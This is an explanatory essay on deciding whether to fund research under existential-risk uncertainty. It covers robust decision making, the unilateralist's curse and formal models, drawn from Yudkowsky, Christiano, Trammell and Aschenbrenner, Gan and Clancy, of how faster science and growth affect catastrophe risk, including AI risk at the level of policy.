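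Spreading the money across several measures also reduces the chance of doing harm overall. If the government buys ten equal measures, each with an independent 30% chance of backfiring, the chance that together they raise existential risk is about 5%. That chance would be higher if all ten shared a flaw, such as people taking more risks because they feel protected.

### Testing the programme against many models

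Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, present robust decision making as a response to the problem that any forecast of the distant future is likely to be wrong, and a plan designed around one forecast may fail badly. The method works roughly as follows:

1. List the possible actions, the uncertainties outside the decision-makers' control, the measures of success and the relationships that connect them.
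2. Use a computer to generate between hundreds and millions of scenarios, each combining one strategy with one guess about how the world works.
3. Calculate how well each strategy does in each scenario. Analysts often measure its regret, the gap between its result and the best result that any available strategy could have achieved there.
4. Look for a strategy with small regret in a wide range of scenarios, and have the computer search for cases where it fails.
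5. Use those failures to design better strategies, and repeat the test.

The repetition matters because the best option may not be on the original list. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, a BSPS article, gives the example of planners comparing flood walls, who might use the first results to think of a new arrangement. Lempert and colleagues say robust strategies are often adaptive, meaning they change as people learn more.

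Rennels and colleagues applied the method to climate policy. They built their 100 models by combining five projections of population, economic growth and emissions with two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming. They found the best policy for each model, then tested each of those policies in all 100 models.

The robust policy, the one with the smallest maximum regret, reached full decarbonisation in 2050. About 80% of the policies took longer, and 30% took until after 2100. Under the robust policy, peak warming averaged 2.2°C and never exceeded 2.6°C in any model, after averaging over the uncertainty within each one. Across all 10,000 combinations of policy and model, peak warming averaged 2.6°C and reached as much as 5°C.

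The robust policy is strict because emitting too much is a worse mistake than emitting too little. An excess of about 500 billion tonnes of carbon caused roughly four times as much regret, on average, as a shortfall of the same size, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as great. Rennels and colleagues found that the worst cases came mainly from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth. Someone who thinks those models are wrong has a reason to prefer a slower policy. But the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the worst cases, because the policy with the smallest average regret also reached full decarbonisation in 2050. The study didn't test policies that could change as people learned more.

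The official has a harder task because she has no published models to combine. She would have to invent most of the scenarios herself.

### Robust satisficing

Researchers who use robust decision making often recommend an option that is good enough in as many cases as possible over one that is best in a single case. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) calls this rule robust satisficing and defends it by analogy with an election in which each probability assignment that the evidence allows is a voter.

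Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a carbon tax with subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. The combined policy wins. If the ballot instead lists two versions of the combined policy, with larger and smaller subsidies, its supporters may split evenly, so that the tax alone wins with 40% against 30% for each version. Listing a second version would be a bad reason to change policy. Under approval voting, people vote for every option they find acceptable, so most supporters of one version would also vote for the other, and the split would do no damage. Robust satisficing works in the same way as approval voting.

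The defence depends on a fixed standard of what is acceptable. Under a standard based on regret, adding an option can change whether the existing ones are acceptable, because regret is measured against the best available option. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute standard, especially for catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would still be a catastrophe even if people discovered that they could no longer prevent it.

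The rule also depends on which models the analyst includes. Suppose the official requires at least $3 billion in net direct benefits and no expected increase in existential risk, and tests four probabilities of harm: 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6. The original programme passes at two of the four. Adding 0.35 and 0.4 would make that four of six, while adding 0.65 and 0.7 instead would make it two of six. Research with $133 million of protection passes at every probability if the protection works and costs no more than Shulman and Thornley's minimum implies. Not funding the research fails at every probability, but only because she requires $3 billion in net direct benefits.

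Counting models in this way may amount to giving each an equal probability, which the method was supposed to avoid. As a partial answer, Mogensen and Thorstad argue that if the evidence doesn't support any single probability assignment, none in the set has to be the correct one, so measuring how many favour an option doesn't mean assigning probabilities to them. They find the objection harder to answer when analysts count possible futures, since exactly one of those will happen. They also note that the method is too new to have a record of good long-term results. Even if approval voting is better than choosing the option with the most first-place votes, some other voting rule might be better still.

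### Consulting others before acting alone

An official who finds a version of the programme she likes should consider whether others could have funded the same work but chose not to. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study cases where several people or organisations could each take an action that affects everyone. Even if all of them care only about the common good, they will act too often if each relies on its own judgement, because the most optimistic one can go ahead alone.

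For example, suppose some dangerous research would do one unit of harm, and ten governments estimate its value with independent errors that have a standard deviation of one unit. Each government has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the research is beneficial. There is an 82% chance that at least one of them thinks so and funds it. If they averaged their estimates before deciding, the chance of funding it would be below 1 in 1,000.

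*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the curse with the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. The EA Forum's entry on the unilateralist's curse gives examples such as leaking information about weapons, one country using geoengineering on its own and introducing rabbits to Australia. It suggests that people who could act alone should discuss the decision, make it as a group or defer to one another.

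Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity that would discourage people from acting alone. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that they concede the historical record doesn't support the principle. Conformity can also prevent good actions. If the research in the example did one unit of good instead, and each of the ten governments had a veto, there would be an 82% chance that at least one blocked it. It is therefore better for the governments to pool their estimates than for each to have a veto.

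The official should worry most about the parts of the programme that other countries could easily have funded but didn't, particularly work on pathogens. Before going ahead, she should ask why they declined. If they thought the work was too dangerous, she should raise her estimate of the harm, but if they couldn't afford it, she can infer little about the risk from their refusal. Asking is less useful if everyone relies on the same mistaken assumption, because consulting more people doesn't correct a shared error.

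## Testing the rough answer against formal models of science and growth

The official's verdict on the research budget depends on scores that she largely made up. She can check them against other people's work on the more general question of whether faster science and economic growth raise or lower existential risk. Some have argued about it with informal lists like hers, and others have built mathematical models. A model can rest on guesses too, but building one requires writing down every assumption, so the official can see which one determines whether risk rises or falls.

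### An informal exchange about growth

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013), who works on AI risk, argued that slower growth would probably be good news. He assumed that humanity's future depends on whether someone builds friendly AI (FAI), meaning advanced AI that reliably does what is good for people, before someone else builds unfriendly AI. He thought friendly AI needs a long series of insights, each building on the last, so extra researchers can't speed it up much. Unfriendly AI, in his view, is easier to assemble from pieces that many teams develop at once, and it benefits more from computing power. He concluded that faster growth would bring unfriendly AI forward by more than friendly AI.

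Yudkowsky anticipated the arguments that economic growth helps AI safety by giving people more money to spend on it and by producing more geniuses who might work on it. He rejected both because growth does the same for the rest of AI research. He wasn't proposing that anyone try to slow the economy, and he expected any one person's effect to be very small.

A commenter, Wei Dai, gave a numerical example of the argument. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and researchers now do 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. In both cases, people have done 100 units of work on friendly AI by then, so growth only leaves less time for something else to improve the odds. Yudkowsky suggested that the effective altruism movement might improve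 them, since it was growing faster than the economy.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that the argument needs five claims to be true together:

1. The future depends mainly on whether AI is friendly.
2. Advanced AI will come fairly soon, and people are already doing the relevant work.
3. Friendliness depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI can keep its goals stable.
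4. The main obstacle to that theory is the number of steps that researchers must take in order.
5. A 1% rise in economic activity noticeably changes how much AI research happens in parallel.

He gave each of the claims at most a 50% chance, and all five together less than 1%. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. Before the first Moon landing, a sceptic could have listed many plausible requirements, including some that turned out to be unnecessary, and left out other ways of getting there.

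Christiano argued that growth doesn't speed up wars and accidents as much as it speeds up useful work. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a great-power war each year, and a dangerous technology is 50 years away. If growth brings the technology forward by five years, there are five fewer years in which a war could happen first. He also expected a better-educated society to make better decisions about AI. But he thinks a general speed-up matters little in the long run, because progress must eventually level off and faster progress brings problems forward almost as quickly as solutions. He thinks it matters much more which kinds of progress come first.

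Yudkowsky's argument depends on growth not speeding up slow, cumulative thought about safety, and Christiano's depends on growth not speeding up war. If growth sped everything up equally, neither argument would show whether it raises or lowers existential risk. Growth is also only a rough guide to the pace of research. Another commenter noted that a new cold war could slow the economy while speeding up military technology, and Yudkowsky agreed that research is a small enough part of the economy for almost any other effect to outweigh that of growth.

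### Less time at each level of technology

The first formal model considers the case where everything does speed up equally. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the hazard rate δ, the chance of an existential catastrophe per year, depends only on the level of technology *A*. Humanity's chance of surviving for ever is

survival = exp(−cumulative risk),

where cumulative risk is the sum of the hazard rate over all future years. Since technology passes through each level once, one can add up the same risk by level instead of by year:

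cumulative risk = ∫ δ(*A*) ÷ (speed of progress at *A*) d*A*.

Speed is in the denominator, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. Suppose people need 100 years to get through a stage with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. The stage adds 0.1 to cumulative risk, or about a 10% chance of catastrophe. If they go through it twice as fast, it adds 0.05.

In this model, faster growth lowers total risk if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero quickly enough for its sum over time to be finite. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain eventually, and a temporary speed-up doesn't change that. Stopping progress is the worst choice, because it leaves the hazard rate above zero for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be lower for a while, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again.

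The result holds only if every technology and safeguard that affects the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where they don't. The hazard rate rises in proportion to technology, which grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, where *t* is the number of years from now, and an independent safeguard divides the hazard rate by (1 + *t*)². If the hazard rate starts at 1% a year and *k* is 0.5, cumulative risk (the hazard rate summed over all future time) is 0.02, and humanity has a 98% chance of surviving for ever. If technology speeds up so that *k* is 1.2 while the safeguard stays on its old schedule, the hazard rate still falls every year, but cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

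### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Nothing so far explains why the hazard rate should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner attribute the fall to safety being a luxury. A rich person gains little from consuming more and has a more valuable life to lose, so a rich society should give up more consumption to protect itself.

In their model, technology *A* sets how much a society could consume. A planner decides what fraction *x* it actually consumes, and giving up the rest makes it safer. The hazard rate is

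δ = constant × *A*^α × *x*^β,

where β is greater than both α and 1, and α is greater than zero. The curvature of utility, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of welfare, and at higher values each doubling adds less than the one before. If we treat the value of the future as constant for simplicity, the planner's best choice makes the hazard rate proportional to

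*A*^−(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1).

If γ is above 1, the exponent is negative, so the hazard rate falls as technology advances. With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 2, a society that becomes able to produce eight times as much consumes only twice as much, and its hazard rate halves.

A poor society would choose to consume everything it can, so the hazard rate at first rises with technology. It falls only once the society is rich enough to give up some consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", and it gives an economic reason to believe in the time of perils that Thorstad doubts. Faster growth then helps by shortening the dangerous period and by giving people a more valuable future to protect now. In an earlier solo version, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe might still be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy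 and research quickly becomes less productive.

Some evidence suggests that rich countries pay more for safety. Health takes up a growing share of their research and spending, and the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply in the United States since 1970. But these are mostly protections that people buy for themselves or their fellow citizens. The forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* credits Carl Shulman with the objection that governments build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. The model assumes a single planner with no rivals, so it leaves out the sixth entry on the official's list.

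### When speed itself is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk, the ongoing risk of living at a certain level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from taking a new step, such as running an experiment for the first time. If each experiment carries a fixed chance of disaster, running them sooner doesn't change the total transition risk. But if running many at once makes each one more dangerous, for example because inspectors can't keep up, faster progress raises the total.

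A simple calculation shows how the two kinds combine. Suppose state risk is *s* per year, and transition risk per year is *c* × speed². To cover a fixed stretch of progress, humanity takes a total risk proportional to

*s* ÷ speed + *c* × speed,

which is lowest when speed = √(*s* ÷ *c*). If state risk is nine times as high, the safest speed is three times as fast. If there is no state risk, slower is always safer.

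The revised paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that there is a safest rate of growth, which is "typically positive and may easily be high". Up to that rate, people don't have to choose between consumption and survival. According to a passage from the revision quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate stays above zero as long as any state risk exists. This is a weaker claim than saying that faster growth is safer, because a society may already be growing faster than the safest rate.

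*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same division to study a slowdown in AI development. Slowing down by itself adds months of state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. It helps only if researchers use the time to learn how to make AI safer. In Gan's scenario, an AI company at full speed has a 75% chance, over about 18 months, of causing an irreversible loss of human control. The chance falls to 8% if the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original schedule while giving safety research whatever computing power that schedule doesn't need. Under this plan, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

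The 8% depends on safety research being productive enough. Gan's regulator wants to cap the monthly risk and allow no more than a year's delay, and no policy can do both if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed in the scenario. Nobody has measured that productivity, and the 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) likewise treats the choice between faster and slower research as a question about hazards and productivity, not about people's preferences.

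### A one-year pause in science

These models are used to find how to make catastrophe least likely. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, also counts the ordinary benefits of science, as the official has to. He compares the world as it is with one where all science stops for a year and then resumes. With the pause, people eventually lose a year's worth of gains in income and health, but what Clancy calls the time of perils also arrives a year later. He uses that term only for the period when small groups can engineer viruses much deadlier than natural ones.

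He explains the comparison with a parent who cares about one child and one grandchild. The child will be born just as the dangerous period starts, and from then on everyone has an extra chance *d* of dying each year. A year of science means one more dangerous year. If the child dies in it, the grandchild is never born, so the cost is 2*d* lifetimes. Only the grandchild gains from the science, by a fraction *x* of a lifetime's welfare through higher income and *y* through longer life. Science is worth having if

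*d* < (*x* + *y*) ÷ 2.

Clancy assumes that a year of science raises incomes by 0.25%, which he converts to an *x* of 0.125%. Life expectancy had been rising by about a third of a year annually, and he attributes 56% of that rise to science, so *y* is about 0.26%. The break-even value of *d* is therefore about 0.2% a year. In his preferred model, which covers everyone on Earth, it is 0.12%.

To estimate the actual danger, Clancy uses the tournament on existential risk, in which superforecasters (people with a good record on short-term questions) debated with specialists. He calculates *d* from their final answers. The superforecasters' answers imply about 0.002% a year, equivalent to an extra Covid-sized pandemic every 48 years. The biosecurity experts' answers imply 0.0385%, or one about every two and a half years. Both are well below 0.12%, so science would be worth its risks on either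 forecast if engineered viruses could kill many people but never end civilisation.

Accounting for extinction changes the result. The experts' answers imply that the dangerous period adds 0.0228% a year to the risk of human extinction, about 140 times the superforecasters' figure. In one version of Clancy's model, the experts' forecast makes faster science undesirable if the future is worth more than 100 years of the world's current welfare. With the superforecasters' forecast, that threshold would be far higher, at around 14,000 years if it rises in proportion as the risk falls.

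We can compare these thresholds with the official's stakes by converting them to dollars. In Clancy's model, a year of healthy life is worth about $100,000 to someone earning $50,000, so a year of welfare for 8 billion people is worth $8 × 10^14. The experts' threshold is then $8 × 10^16 and the superforecasters' is about $10^19, close to the official's two larger stakes.

Clancy prefers the superforecasters' figures but calls the evidence of a coming dangerous period weak. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part, and most changes in risk over time were smaller than the variation among the answers. His figures also leave out dangers from AI and other technologies.

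Clancy's result also depends on what ends the dangerous period. He assumes a 2% chance each year that something such as transformative AI changes the world so much that past trends no longer apply, and in his main model a pause in science doesn't affect this chance. A pause therefore shortens the dangerous period by delaying its start. If science ended the danger, for instance by producing defences against any virus, a pause would delay the end as well. Clancy also considers this possibility, which could favour speeding science up.

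### How the curvature of utility changes the acceptable risk

The economist Chad Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much existential risk people should accept in return for faster growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that he assumes this trade-off exists. Even if it does, the answer depends heavily on γ, the same curvature that determines how much a rich society spends on safety.

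Suppose, for example, that society faces a one-off gamble on a technology that will permanently multiply everyone's income but might kill everyone first. On Clancy's scale, where a year at today's income is worth 2 units, the largest risk worth taking for the sake of people now alive is as follows.

| Income multiplied by | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 20% | 16% |
| 10 | 54% | 31% | 20% |
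| Any amount, however large | up to 100% | up to 33% | up to 20% |

At γ = 1, a large enough rise in income justifies almost any risk. At γ = 3, welfare has a ceiling, and becoming ten times richer brings people close to it. This ceiling doesn't limit the gains from longer lives. If the technology doubled everyone's lifespan at today's income, a risk of up to 50% would be worth taking at any γ.

Curvature hardly matters to the direct comparison for the research budget, because the programme changes incomes so little that all three columns would give nearly the same answer. It matters much more to whether the country will spend its extra wealth on safety. A high γ therefore makes people less willing to gamble on growth, but it also gives them more reason to expect growth to make them safer.

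### The assumption that decides each sign

Most of these disagreements are about what faster progress brings forward and what it leaves on its old schedule.

| Argument | What stays on its old schedule | Effect of faster progress on existential risk | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Step-by-step work on AI safety | Raises it | Safety work gains as much from extra people and money |
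| Christiano | Wars and accidents | Lowers it slightly | Dangerous technology gains more than protection |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, state risk | Nothing | Lowers it or leaves it unchanged | Safeguards fall behind |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, with transition risk | Nothing | Lowers it up to some speed | Growth is already above that speed |
| Clancy | The end of the dangerous period | Raises it, though the benefits may be worth it | Science ends the danger |
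| Gan | The growth of computing power | Raises it, if slower companies use the time for safety research | Safety research is unproductive |

Jones isn't in the table because his question is how much risk to accept, not which way growth pushes it.

### The models and the research budget

The official's upper bound on the harm, 33 in 100 million, came from bringing world research forward by about three hours. In the state-risk model, research also brings forward the end of the danger, so humanity spends three hours less at today's hazard rate and existential risk falls by 33 in 100 million. If the danger ends on a date that research can't change, as Clancy assumes, starting it three hours sooner raises the risk by the same amount. The official's list has no entry for leaving the dangerous period sooner, and that benefit could be as large as everything she lists under Con.

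She can also compare her score of −30 for dangerous technology with the models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Clancy put spending on science at about $360 billion a year. $1 billion is 1/360 of that, a much larger share than it is of the $3 trillion the world spends on all research. If the programme causes 1/360 of the extinction risk that Clancy attributes to a year of science, the score is −63 on the experts' forecast and about −0.5 on the superforecasters'. Her −30 lies between them, though the forecasts cover only engineered viruses and her score also covers other weapons and computing.

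The largest change is to the direct benefit. Clancy estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000. If the programme did as well, its net benefit would be $69 billion instead of $4 billion. The next table uses that figure and keeps her other five scores, which add up to +12.

| Forecast for dangerous technology | Total score | Net value, stake of $10^16 | Net value, stake of $10^17 | Net value, stake of $10^19 |
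|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, −0.5 | +12 | +$70 billion | +$81 billion | +$1.2 trillion |
| The official, −30 | −18 | +$67 billion | +$51 billion | −$1.7 trillion |
| Biosecurity experts, −63 | −51 | +$64 billion | +$18 billion | −$5 trillion |

At $10^17, she should fund the programme on every forecast, but with her original $4 billion she would fund it only on the superforecasters' forecast. So at this stake she would learn more from checking her $5 billion estimate than from thinking further about extinction. She shouldn't simply replace that estimate with $70 billion, because Clancy's figure is an average over all of science, and the next billion dollars may do less good. If the ministry has good evidence that this programme will return $5 billion, that evidence should count for more than Clancy's average.

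The models also make her +3 for greater wealth less secure. Suppose the world economy produces $100 trillion a year, so that $5 billion makes it 0.005% richer. With the illustrative values of α, β and γ, and a hazard rate of 0.1%, a year of that extra wealth lowers existential risk by about 2 units if the world is already paying for safety as the model's planner would, but raises it by 5 units if the world is still on the rising part of the curve, where it adopts every technology that raises consumption.

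She can do little about most of these uncertainties, but she can control how balanced the programme is. In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann thought useful and harmful technologies were so intertwined that any separation between them would probably break down within a decade. Clancy replies that even several years of separation could be valuable if transformative AI is close. This supports choosing projects that speed up protection more than danger, since that helps whether or not research ends the dangerous period.

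At a stake of $10^19, the decision still depends on *q*, the probability that the danger ends on a date that research can't change. None of the models gives a value for *q*, so she has to judge it herself. Suppose the three-hour shift is the programme's only effect on existential risk. The expected harm is then (2*q* − 1) × 33 units, and even with a net benefit of $69 billion, she should reject the programme if *q* is above 0.51.
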